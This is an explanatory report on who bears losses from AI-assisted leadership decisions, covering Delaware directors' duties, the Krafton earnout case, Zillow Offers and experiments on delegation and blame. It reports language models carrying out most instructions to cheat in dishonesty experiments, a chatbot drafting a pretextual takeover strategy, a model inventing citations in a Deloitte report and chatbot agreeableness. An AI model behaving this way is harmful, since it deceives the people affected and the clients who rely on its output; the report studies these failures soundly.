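# Who bears the cost when AI-assisted leadership decisions go badly

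## The decision-makers, their duties and the kinds of loss

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person with the authority to decide makes after consulting an AI system or by adopting its output. Company leaders now make such decisions about prices, jobs, acquisitions and contracts. Some of these decisions fail, and the loss may be borne by shareholders whose stock drops, workers, customers, an insurer or, occasionally, the person who decided. Company law, contracts and insurance policies determine who bears it. Most of those rules are older than the AI systems, and their drafters had human advisers in mind.

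How often leaders consult AI before deciding is hard to measure, because surveys mostly cover AI use in general. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical working week, 28% did not use AI at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The average was 1.5 hours. In Britain, the share of non-users fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year, so use is probably higher by now. But hours of use are a poor measure of AI's role in decisions, because an executive could spend an hour polishing emails or ten minutes asking whether to buy a competitor.

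A Norwegian survey is more directly relevant, but its sample is weaker. In *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026) collected 777 usable responses from board members. About 73% of those who answered the question had used or tried AI in board work. Of the users, 43% drafted communications with it, 19% worked through strategic scenarios and 20% assessed risks, so roughly one respondent in seven had used AI to assess a risk facing the company. The respondents volunteered, and the Norwegian School of Economics ran the survey with Orgbrain, a firm that sells board software with AI features. Lang and colleagues treat the adoption figures as an upper bound.

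### Who decides, and for whom

A company's directors sit on the board that governs it. Its officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, run it day to day. Much of the law discussed here comes from Delaware, the legal home of more than half of the largest American public companies. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director with or without cause. Officers answer to the board, which normally hires and fires the chief executive.

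The statute also requires every director to be "a natural person", which rules out an AI system as a board member. A well-known maxim goes further, holding that "A computer can never be held accountable" and so "must never make a management decision". People attribute it to IBM training material from 1979, but the evidence is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced it to an image that someone posted on Twitter in February 2017. The page in the image may well be genuine, but the poster reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched for a copy without finding one. Bonderud's *AI decision-making* (2025), an article on IBM's own website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and gives no further source. Delaware's rule is much narrower than the maxim, because nothing in § 141 stops human directors from asking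 a computer what to do.

Directors owe the company two duties, which Delaware sets out for lay readers in *The Delaware Way*. The first, the duty of care, concerns how they decide. They must inform themselves and act with reasonable diligence. They need to read only what is material to the decision, but they must read what management gives them critically. A court reviewing their care will consider how long they had the material, what it contained, how hard they questioned it and whether they took expert advice. They breach this duty only through gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Otherwise, courts generally refuse to second-guess an honest and informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest, a presumption called the business judgment rule.

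The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and for the company's interests, not their own. It also forbids them to make the company break the law for profit, and obliges them to make good-faith efforts to see that the company has policies for obeying the law. A company's charter may free directors from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care (lawyers call this exculpation), but not for a breach of the duty of loyalty. Under such a charter, a director who read an AI forecast too hastily may owe no damages, while one who used it as cover for a deal that enriched her family can still be liable, even if the company lost the same amount.

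Officers owe these duties too, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Gantler v. Stephens*, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2009). A commentator at another firm, Allen Matkins, objects that officers' duties are not identical to directors', because officers are the company's agents and their duties come from the law of agency. The distinction can matter for AI use because an agent must follow instructions. If a board bans public chatbots from merger work and the finance chief uses one anyway, she has disobeyed her principal, however carefully she checked the answer.

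### How leaders use AI, and what can go wrong

The simplest use of AI is for advice. A chief executive asks a question, weighs the answer against other considerations and decides. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes board members who also use AI this way, to get through their board papers and draft challenging questions for meetings. A company can also build a model into a routine process, such as scoring loan applications, where a leader approves the model once and never sees the individual cases. Or it can delegate a task to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human input and can send messages or place orders itself.

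A leader who uses a built-in model or an agent makes her own decision earlier, when she chooses to install the system and sets its limits. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* treats that choice as part of the board's responsibility for strategy, even if the board has committees or technology officers below it. These categories overlap in practice, because a chief executive who approves every recommendation unread has delegated the task, even if she signs each one.

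The losses differ as well, and the kind of loss largely determines who can sue. Three invented companies show how.

A furniture retailer's chief executive asks an AI system whether to open forty stores abroad. The forecast is favourable, the board approves, and two years later the company shuts the stores at a loss of $200 million. Nobody broke a law or a promise, and the loss is the company's, so any claim against the directors belongs to the company. Boards rarely sue their own members, so the law lets a shareholder bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Any recovery goes to the company, so shareholders gain only to the extent that their stock rises in value.

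The staff of the forty stores cannot bring such a suit. Directors owe their duties to the corporation for the ultimate benefit of its "residual claimants", according to a Delaware opinion excerpted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*. These are the people who own what remains after everyone else has been paid, which in a solvent company means the shareholders. Some countries' statutes require directors to consider employees too, but *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* finds that employees there have very little ability to enforce this.

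If the retailer's chief executive had also told the market that outside experts had tested the forecast, when none had, people who bought shares relying on that statement could join a securities class action, a suit by investors who say that misleading statements distorted the price at which they traded. Any money recovered would go to those investors, not to the company. Their complaint would be about the false statement, so they could bring it even if the decision about the stores had been sensible.

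The second company is a dairy that lets a model choose which refrigerated trucks its mechanics inspect. The model does not select a truck with a failing compressor, and customers fall ill. As outsiders, they sue the dairy (the deployer, because it uses the model) directly, perhaps along with the vendor that supplied the model. They need not show that any director breached a duty to the company, but they may have to show negligence. Negligence rests on a separate "duty of care" that a business can owe to people it might hurt, which is often confused with the directors' duty of the same name. It may also be unclear which firm owes this duty to the customers. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists the firms that may be involved in one system: those that prepared the data, trained the model, fine-tuned it,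 wrote the surrounding software and put it to use.

The third is a builder whose AI agent manages its timber orders. Prices drop, and the agent cancels a supply contract with eleven months still to run. The supplier sues for breach, and it generally doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, because the builder promised to buy the timber and didn't. If the agent had instead agreed on prices with a rival's agent, a possibility the Law Commission raises, a competition authority could intervene and overcharged customers could sue. An AI that only gives advice can lead to the same kind of trouble, as happened when the chief executive of the game publisher Krafton consulted ChatGPT about a payment the company might owe the sellers of a studio.

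A loss can also shift to someone else after the first lawsuit. Once the dairy has compensated its customers, a shareholder may bring a derivative suit to recover the money for the company from its directors. That suit would depend on what the board knew and did about the model, which is much harder to prove than the customers' claim about the trucks.

### Four senses of "responsible"

When people ask who was responsible for a failure, they often mean different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of responsibility, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) and *What's my role?* (2024) both apply his scheme to AI, separating the duties of a role from causal, legal and moral responsibility. Both papers treat having to pay compensation as part of legal liability. To trace who bears the cost, it is better to treat payment separately, which gives four questions: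 who caused the loss, whom people blame for it, who is legally liable, and who pays.

In the dairy's case, the answers could all differ. The model's ranking and a worn compressor both helped to cause the illness. The newspapers blame the chief executive, who bought the model to save on inspections. A court holds the dairy liable, its insurer pays the customers, and its shareholders bear the higher premium the following year. None of these roles implies the next. A person who causes harm she could not have foreseen may escape blame. An employer may be liable for what an employee did, and *What's my role?* notes that such vicarious responsibility requires no causal contribution.

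An AI system can cause a loss but cannot be responsible for it in any other sense. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats AI systems as neither legal persons nor moral agents, so they can have tasks but no duties, and the Law Commission points out that nobody can sue or prosecute one. People may still blame the system. *No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study, uses the term "accountability displacement" for the ways blame moves away from those who ought to carry it. Some of this is deliberate, through disclaimers and terms of service, and some happens because a system that talks like a person looks like someone who could be at fault.

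A person whom a court finds liable may lose far less than the sum they are ordered to pay. If a judge orders a director to pay $10 million, the company may be able to reimburse her (indemnification), or an insurer may pay under a directors' and officers' policy, which covers claims against a company's leaders. The director may also not have $10 million.

An accountability gap exists when a loss occurs and nobody who shaped the decision has to answer or pay for it. It is wider than what the Law Commission calls a "liability gap", where no person or company is liable at all. In the Commission's example, a company hands all its communications with investors to an AI system, which learns that false statements sell and starts making them. The relevant crime requires that someone knew the statements were false or was reckless about it. No employee read them, so perhaps nobody committed the crime.

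English lawyers disagree about how common such cases will be. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, concluded in July 2026 that existing law can largely cope with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). One speaker whom the Law Gazette quoted on the panel's statement called the gap more theoretical than real, because in practice somebody decided to deploy the system. He conceded that a reasonable decision to deploy might still end in harm, and that causation can be hard to prove. His argument is persuasive about liability but less so about accountability, because the "somebody" a court holds liable will usually be a company, which can pay in full while the executive who chose the system keeps her job and bonus.

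A gap can also open without anyone avoiding responsibility. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) proposes a mechanism called "qualification attrition", the loss of important caveats as analysis passes between people. For example, the retailer's AI forecast might come with a warning that it holds only if the exchange rate does. An analyst might put the warning in a footnote, and the board's slide might leave it out for lack of space. The directors would then approve a number that looks more certain than it is, even though each person did a competent job. The paper presents this as theory, but the pattern is easy to recognise and can also affect human consultants' reports.

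The law leaves some gaps in liability on purpose. The Law Commission observes that much harm already has no liable party and that the question is whether a particular gap is acceptable. Delaware law accepts the gap for lawful but risky business decisions because, according to *The Delaware Way*, sensible shareholders would not want directors to avoid such decisions for fear of a later lawsuit. The retailer's directors might well have paid nothing over their forty stores if they had decided without AI. Anyone who objects to that result in the AI-assisted case has to show that the AI made a difference, for instance because the law's leniency assumed that a person had done the thinking.

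## Documented failures and who paid for them

Showing that the AI made a difference requires knowing what a leader asked, what the system answered and what the company then did. Companies rarely publish any of this. The fullest public account comes from a lawsuit against Krafton, the South Korean publisher of *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, over money it had promised to the sellers of a game studio.

### Krafton and the earnout

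In October 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on how the studio did after the sale. The facts come from the Delaware Court of Chancery's judgment in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), which drew on three days of testimony and a large collection of internal messages.

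The earnout was based on the studio's revenue over its best four consecutive quarters up to the end of 2025, a period that the sellers could extend by six months. Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of that revenue above $69.8 million, until the payout reached its cap at revenue of about $150 million.

Such a formula gives the buyer a reason to delay a big release until the period ends. To protect themselves, the sellers kept "operational control" of the studio, including the choice of when to launch a game. The founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, shared that control with Ted Gill, who ran the business side. It lasted as long as any one of them worked there, and Krafton could fire them only for "Cause", which the contract limited to serious wrongdoing such as fraud, intentional dishonesty or a felony.

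By spring 2025 the studio was preparing to sell an unfinished version of *Subnautica 2* in August and use players' feedback to improve it, as it had with its earlier games. Krafton's finance team forecast sales of more than 1.67 million copies by the end of the year. Krafton would owe an earnout of $191.8 million under its base forecast and $242.2 million under its most optimistic one. Another internal analysis valued the studio at only about $93.5 million.

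Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase and felt the company had overpaid. He told Cleveland that the earnout could sharply reduce the studio's book value and that he would have to answer for it. He also feared looking like a "pushover", and wrote to a colleague that for a registered director this would be a breach of fiduciary duty. So Kim had a personal stake in the decision, although he described it as a duty to the company.

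Some Krafton executives said the game lacked content and was not ready, but others disagreed. Krafton's creative director favoured a release within the year, and Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, told a colleague he was starting to think people were looking for excuses not to pay.

#### What the advisers said

Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, told Kim that the current version of the game wasn't in such bad shape, which would make the point debatable in court. On 2 June she wrote that even if Krafton dismissed the three leaders for cause, it would very probably still owe the earnout if the game met its sales goal, and it might also face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, a summary of the case by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, lawyers at Mayer Brown, credits this warning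 to Krafton's legal team, but the message Will cites came from Park.

Kim then turned to ChatGPT. He soon complained to Park that it had started answering that the earnout was "difficult to cancel". His wording, at least in English translation, leaves open whether earlier answers had been more encouraging, and nobody can check because Kim deleted that chat.

Kim went ahead even though a colleague and a chatbot had both told him that his aim was hard to achieve. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up an internal task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or else carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what to do if there was no deal. It produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which he passed to Richard Yoon, the head of strategy and operations.

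According to Will, Krafton followed most of the strategy's recommendations over the next month. One was to present the dispute to the public as a matter of quality and fans' trust. On 12 June Krafton posted a message on the studio's websites, without the studio's involvement, saying it had asked Cleveland and McGuire to lead the sequel again. The message falsely claimed the two were considering the invitation. Kim had suggested letting ChatGPT draft the message.

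Another recommendation was to lock down the publishing rights and access to the code. Krafton took control of the game's publishing tools on Steam, the largest online shop for the studio's PC games, so Unknown Worlds could no longer release the sequel. The strategy also included preparing materials for a legal defence. Krafton's lawyers sent the founders a letter demanding that they return to their former roles, and staff began collecting evidence of Cleveland's work on films.

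ChatGPT's influence on the firings is less clear. The summary that Will quotes recommends seeking outside advice but does not recommend dismissing anyone, and Kim had been considering dismissals before Park's warning and the chatbot's first recorded answer. By late June the studio's leaders were discussing a buyout with Krafton, but the talks stalled. On 27 June Yoon wrote to Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date."

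Kim seems to have supplied the campaign's aim, ChatGPT much of its structure, and a colleague the final push. The chatbot gave a detailed way forward to someone who had just heard two discouraging answers. A human consultant could have written a similar plan, though perhaps not as quickly, but might also have refused to.

### What the court decided

On 1 July 2025 Krafton dismissed Gill, Cleveland and McGuire and removed them from the studio's board. The only reason it gave for the dismissals was that they intended to release the game too early. The new board, made up of Krafton's people, barred anyone from releasing the game without a majority vote of its members. Gill's replacement already ran another Krafton subsidiary and had never played any of the studio's games.

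Fortis Advisors, a firm representing the studio's former shareholders, sued nine days later. Krafton then dropped its argument about a premature release and claimed instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three leaders had downloaded large amounts of company data.

The first claim had some basis, because both founders had stepped back. After another game failed, Cleveland was spending about four hours a week on a possible *Subnautica* film, and McGuire was researching how games might help children with autism. But Krafton knew this. Its finance staff had processed the founders' voluntary pay cuts, from nearly $400,000 to $100,000 each, and Park had discussed their new roles with Gill and updated Kim. The downloads had also happened, and McGuire alone copied 99,902 files. Dhanawade and colleagues report that the court called the downloads wrongful but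 accepted that the three had acted in good faith to protect the studio's work. They had kept the data confidential and returned it.

Neither argument met the contract's definition of Cause. The court read an "intentional act of dishonesty" as requiring a conscious aim to deceive, and found no such aim. It also applied the "mend the hold" doctrine, which prevented Krafton from relying on reasons it knew about before the dismissals but left out of its termination letters.

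On 16 March 2026 Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill as the studio's chief executive, with control over the game's launch and access to Steam. She didn't restore the founders to their jobs, because the contract required only one of the three to remain. Krafton kept its right to choose the board but could not use it to obstruct Gill. Will also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence, to 15 September 2026. The sellers kept their option to add another six months. The original deadline had passed before the order gave Gill back control of the launch.

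All of this concerned Krafton's contract. The company was the only defendant, and the sellers did not have to prove that Kim had been careless, disloyal or badly advised. No court ruled on whether he had met his own duties as a director of Krafton, or on his remark that giving in would breach them. Those duties would probably fall under South Korean law, since Krafton is a South Korean company.

Dhanawade and colleagues find that the opinion sets no new legal standard for AI use. They say the exchanges with ChatGPT mattered as evidence because they helped show that Krafton's stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. Krafton would have broken the same promise if Kim had written the whole plan himself, but the sellers might have found his motives harder to prove.

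### The settlement and the cost to Krafton

Krafton disagreed with the ruling and said the claims for damages and the earnout were still open, according to its statement in Wccftech's *Judge Orders KRAFTON to Reinstate Unknown Worlds CEO*. Will had left those questions for a second phase of the case, which never reached a decision. *Subnautica 2* went on sale in mid-May 2026, nine months later than the studio had planned, and sold four million copies in five days.

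On 1 July 2026 Krafton disclosed that the sellers had withdrawn the suit by agreement, but it did not disclose the terms (문 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*).

Gill told Bloomberg that everyone at the studio, including recent hires, would receive a share in three annual instalments, and that he would leave as part of the deal, according to The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026). The report's headline describes the person stepping down as the chief executive who used ChatGPT, which would be Kim, but the text makes clear that it was Gill, who ran the studio. The evidence for the sum is weaker. Wccftech relayed a report in The Korean Economic Daily, based on the newspaper's own sources, that Krafton had agreed to pay the full $250 million.

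Krafton's accounts are consistent with that figure but do not confirm it. The company had a net loss of 29.9 billion won in the second quarter, despite record revenue and operating profit for the half-year. On its results call, it blamed losses outside its normal operations, including those related to Unknown Worlds and exchange rates, according to Inven Global's *KRAFTON Reports 73% Revenue Growth in First Half* (2026). A Korean report on the same results, 문 (2026), in *[종합] 크래프톤, 상반기 역대 최대 실적 …'PUBG·서브노티카2' 쌍끌이*, specifically cited the earnout.

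Inven Global's *KRAFTON's Q2 Review* found a valuation loss of 359.46 billion won on financial liabilities in Krafton's half-year report. At an exchange rate of 1,438 won to the dollar, the loss comes to $250 million, which matches the earnout. Krafton's report doesn't say what the loss relates to, so the link to the earnout is an inference.

If Krafton did agree to pay $250 million, the cost of Kim's decision was the amount above what it would have paid if it had let the studio launch its game. Krafton expected to owe most of the money in that case, though The Next Web calls the affair possibly the most expensive ChatGPT consultation in corporate history. Against Krafton's own base forecast, the excess would be about $58 million. Even that may be too high, since the sequel sold far better than Krafton had predicted and might have reached the cap in 2025 too.

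Other losses are easier to attribute to the decision but harder to value in money. Krafton paid for a trial and received the sequel's revenue nine months late. Key staff left the studio during the dispute. Gill also said that developers who worked on the sequel would get significantly more than under the original agreement. The total payout may have risen, or the three leaders may only have taken a smaller share of it. Aftermath reports that the three had already pledged to share the bonus with other workers.

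Krafton bore these costs directly, and its shareholders bore them indirectly. Kim kept his job. At their meeting on 24 March 2026, eight days after the ruling, shareholders approved every item on the agenda, including his reappointment. Lee, a reporter for Digital Today, wrote that one shareholder complained that the leaders took tens of billions of won in pay and were reappointed without producing new hits. The share price was then less than half the IPO price, so the complaint was about much more than the earnout. Asia Business Daily's *Krafton Enters Third Term Under CEO Changhan Kim* also reported the vote. 곽 (2026), in *[컨콜 종합] 크래프톤 "자사주 매입 7000억은 최소…신작 5종 내년 출시*, covered a results call on 10 November in which Kim still spoke for the company as its chief executive.

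The vote shows that a chief executive can lose a prominent case over his own plan, with his messages quoted in the judgment, and remain in charge. It does not prove that shareholders approved of how he had handled the earnout. They were judging his whole record, and they voted before the settlement and the sequel's success.

### Zillow's home-buying business

In 2018, the American property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them. Algorithms helped predict what each house would sell for some months later, and Zillow based its offers on those predictions in thousands of purchases.

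In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes, more than twice as many as in the quarter before, and sold only 3,032. Price growth was slowing, and the company had paid more for many houses than it now expected to get back. On 2 November it told shareholders that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter and expected a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. It also said it would cut about 25% of its workforce, roughly 2,000 people.

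Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had been much harder to forecast than the company expected, but the size of the loss also depended on how many houses it bought. If a model overestimates resale prices by $30,000 per house, the company loses $30 million on a thousand houses and $300 million on ten thousand. The model influenced the price of each house, but management decided how many to buy and how much uncertainty to accept. Opendoor, a rival that also used algorithms to price homes, kept buying in the same market.

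How closely Zillow followed its model is also in dispute. Investors alleged in a lawsuit that managers had fallen behind their purchasing targets and started an effort called Project Ketchup to catch up. According to the investors, Zillow added to the algorithm's prices to win more houses and restricted its pricing experts' ability to correct them. If they are right, part of the overpayment came from people overriding the model. The loss can't be divided neatly between the model's errors and the managers' targets, because each made the other's effect worse.

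The suit is a securities class action over what Zillow told the market about the business. A federal judge in Seattle let much of it proceed in December 2022 and certified a class in August 2024. Certification lets investors sue as a group but does not decide whether anyone misled them.

Shareholders bore the write-downs, and the stock lost about a quarter of its value the day after the announcement. Employees lost their jobs, including some who had no say in how the company priced houses. Barton remained chief executive until August 2024 and then became co-executive chair.

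### Two Australian reversals

In the two Australian cases the sums were much smaller, and people outside management were able to push some of the cost back.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

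The bank reversed the decision in August. It apologised and admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered relevant business factors, so the jobs were not redundant. The affected staff could keep their roles, move to others or leave. As far as the bank's explanation shows, no AI system had recommended the cuts. Managers had overestimated what an AI system could do, which is an ordinary planning error. The workers faced several weeks of uncertainty, and they might have borne the whole loss if a union had not contested the figures. The bank did not publicly name the people who had made the assessment.

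Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review a computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. After the department published Deloitte's report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

A corrected version appeared in October and disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model in preparing the report. The firm agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed, which may explain why it didn't get a full refund. Taxpayers still paid for most of a report whose references nobody had properly checked. Officials and boards rely on such reports, although this case was not itself a failed leadership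 decision, and a client who pays for expert advice may not know that some of it came from a model.

### How these cases became public

Outsiders discovered each of these failures or forced the company to admit it, but the circumstances differed each time. The sellers sued Krafton, and the case produced 1,538 exhibits, including private messages between executives. If the buyout talks of June 2025 had succeeded, the public would probably never have heard of Project X. Zillow is publicly traded, so it had to report its write-downs. The bank's staff had a union, and someone who knew the literature happened to read Deloitte's report.

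Many failures have no such outsider. A private company that loses $5 million on an acquisition after consulting a chatbot may never tell anyone, and its own directors may not know that the chatbot played a part. Good decisions are even less visible. If a chief executive had accepted ChatGPT's first answer and paid an earnout, there would have been no lawsuit to document the decision.

The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI-assisted decisions fail, or whether they fail more often than other decisions. They also overrepresent large losses and disputes in which someone had the motive and means to complain. Press coverage may add to the distortion, because a chatbot makes an ordinary dispute more newsworthy. Companies fought over earnouts before they could consult chatbots, and Fortis Advisors had itself won an earnout ruling against Johnson & Johnson in 2024.

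| Decision | The AI's part | The loss | Who paid | What happened to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krafton takes over its studio to avoid an earnout (2025) | ChatGPT said the earnout was difficult to cancel, then wrote a strategy that Krafton mostly followed | A trial, a nine-month delay and a settlement on undisclosed terms; the press reported $250 million, most of which Krafton had expected to owe anyway | Krafton, and indirectly its shareholders | Shareholders reappointed Kim eight days after the ruling; he was still chief executive in November 2026 |
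| Zillow buys thousands of homes for resale (2018–2021) | Algorithms predicted resale prices; investors allege that managers raised the offers | A $304 million write-down in one quarter, with further losses expected | Shareholders, and the quarter of the workforce that lost their jobs | Barton stayed chief executive until August 2024, then became co-executive chair |
| Commonwealth Bank cuts 45 jobs (2025) | Managers overestimated how much work a voice bot would save | Weeks of uncertainty for staff, and the savings the bank had expected | The staff at first, then the bank | The bank did not name those responsible |
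| Deloitte Australia delivers a report with invented references (2025) | A generative model helped to prepare the report | Part of a fee of about A$440,000, and the cost of corrections | Deloitte refunded the last instalment; taxpayers paid the rest | Deloitte did not publicly name those responsible |

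## Whether AI advice changes how leaders decide and how they are blamed

These cases can't show how much difference the AI made, because there is no matching company whose leaders took the same decision without it. Experiments come closer, because researchers randomly assign who gets a machine's help. They test whether AI makes the person deciding less honest or less careful and, separately, whether other people then blame that person less. For example, a chief executive might check a forecast less carefully because it came from an AI system and still take all the blame when it proves wrong.

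### Honesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, many of them based on a die-rolling task that psychologists often use to measure cheating. Participants watched ten rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point. An honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60.

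In the first study, of 597 Americans, about 95% of those who reported the die rolls themselves were honest. The others had a simple computer program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to write down what the program should report for each number on the die. About half were honest when they picked a set of example reports for the program to learn from. About 15% were honest when they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, of 801 people, those offered the program could report the rolls themselves instead, and the percentages were much the same among those who used it.

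Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie. They may slightly overstate the effect, because they counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and some participants may have seen one notch towards profit as harmless. But an executive who tells an AI agent to cut the cost of customer refunds by 20%, and never asks how, is giving a similar instruction.

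She could say the same to a human manager, who might object. Köbis and colleagues compared the two by having 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and people did not clearly ask for more of it from machines. The agents differed much more in how often they complied. In this die task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though obeying paid better. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

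The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now well out of date. Current models may refuse more often, although GPT-4, which Köbis and colleagues call the legacy model, was the easiest of the four to restrain with a reminder about honesty. The most reliable way to prevent cheating was to end each request with an explicit ban on misreporting, but a manager who wants the cheating is unlikely to add one. Better models wouldn't change the result for the dial, because the program behind it was not a language model.

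Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the dice. A chief executive could gain a bonus and lose her career, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages among executives. It is more plausible that vague instructions would also make dishonesty easier for her, because she could say she never asked for it.

### Care and confidence

An honest leader may still rely on AI too much. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then consulted ChatGPT, and others talked with their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident and their forecasts got worse, while the peer discussions made people more cautious and improved their forecasts.

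The accuracy result is fragile because everyone was forecasting the same company's shares. If Nvidia had surged instead, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The rise in confidence is more informative because it doesn't depend on what the share price did next. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several causes, including that ChatGPT relied on past trends and that the managers deferred to a source that seemed authoritative.

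Other research supports the explanation about trends. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models gave too much weight to a share's recent performance and were too optimistic about its future. Such a model will tend to favour a share that has been rising. In a January 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Green reported that the models showed these biases even though they could explain them correctly, and that better prompts helped only modestly.

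The managers used ChatGPT as it was in 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have since done well against people in forecasting contests. A leader who consults a current system may therefore get a better forecast. She may also check it less, which might be a sensible use of her time if the system is usually right. *Agentic Loafing*, a qualitative study of podcast discussions about AI at work, quotes a speaker who says that people screening an AI's results just think "Great. Tick, tick, tick" after a while.

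A chatbot's tendency to agree makes the problem worse. In *Unstable Intelligence*, researchers asked ChatGPT to judge whether research hypotheses had turned out to be true. It correctly identified the unsupported ones only 13.6% of the time in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025. A leader who asks whether her merger will raise profits may get a "yes" too often for the same reason. The tendency has limits. When Krafton's chief executive consulted ChatGPT, it repeatedly answered that the earnout was difficult to cancel.

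Professional training does not seem to be enough to protect people from bad AI advice. In an experiment with more than 750 Boston Consulting Group consultants, those who used GPT-4 did 40% better than the others at developing a new product but 23% worse at solving a business problem from performance data and an interview (Fortune, 2023). GPT-4 is old, and newer models would probably do better on the second task. The more lasting difficulty is that users can't easily tell in advance which tasks a system will get wrong.

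### Blame after delegation

Leaders used other people to avoid blame long before they could use machines. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether this works, using students in Zurich who played in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points fairly, with five for each person, or unfairly, with nine each for himself and a second player and one each for the other two. He could also let the second player choose between these splits. One of the other two players could then spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

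First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. When the losers could punish, 56% of first players delegated, compared with 17% when they couldn't. Many first players evidently saw, without being told, that delegating would reduce their punishment.

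Bartling and Fischbacher explain this with a measure of responsibility. They add up how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split, and each player's responsibility is his share of that total. Of the first players, 17% chose the unfair split directly and 56% delegated, and about 40% of the second players who got the choice chose the unfair split. Before anyone moved, the probability of an unfair split was therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 39%. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the second player's unfair choice raised it to 100%, so on this measure the second player bore nearly all the responsibility.

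In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. If it did, he lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing unfairly himself. Delegating to the die therefore reduced his punishment, but by much less than delegating to a person did. An AI system can give reasons for its choice, as a person can, but like the die, it has no points to lose.

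In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) compared delegating to a person with delegating to an algorithm. At a German university, 149 participants solved visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's pay. The delegate was another person for some participants and an algorithm with a similar error rate for others. The stranger could then raise or lower the participant's pay.

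When the algorithm failed, the people who had relied on it received 12.96 units on average, compared with 8.53 for people whose own answers had failed. With human delegates the figures were 8.26 and 7.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine protects people from blame more than delegating to a person does, the opposite of what the Zurich die suggests. The human delegates in Germany drew less of the blame than those in Zurich, perhaps because they had only made mistakes, whereas the Zurich delegates had chosen to be unfair.

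The German evidence is also weak. The advantage of delegating to the algorithm was worth about 44 euro cents and was barely statistically significant. Feier and colleagues didn't directly test whether it was larger than the advantage of delegating to a person. Participants didn't exploit the advantage, since they delegated to the machine only slightly more often than to a person.

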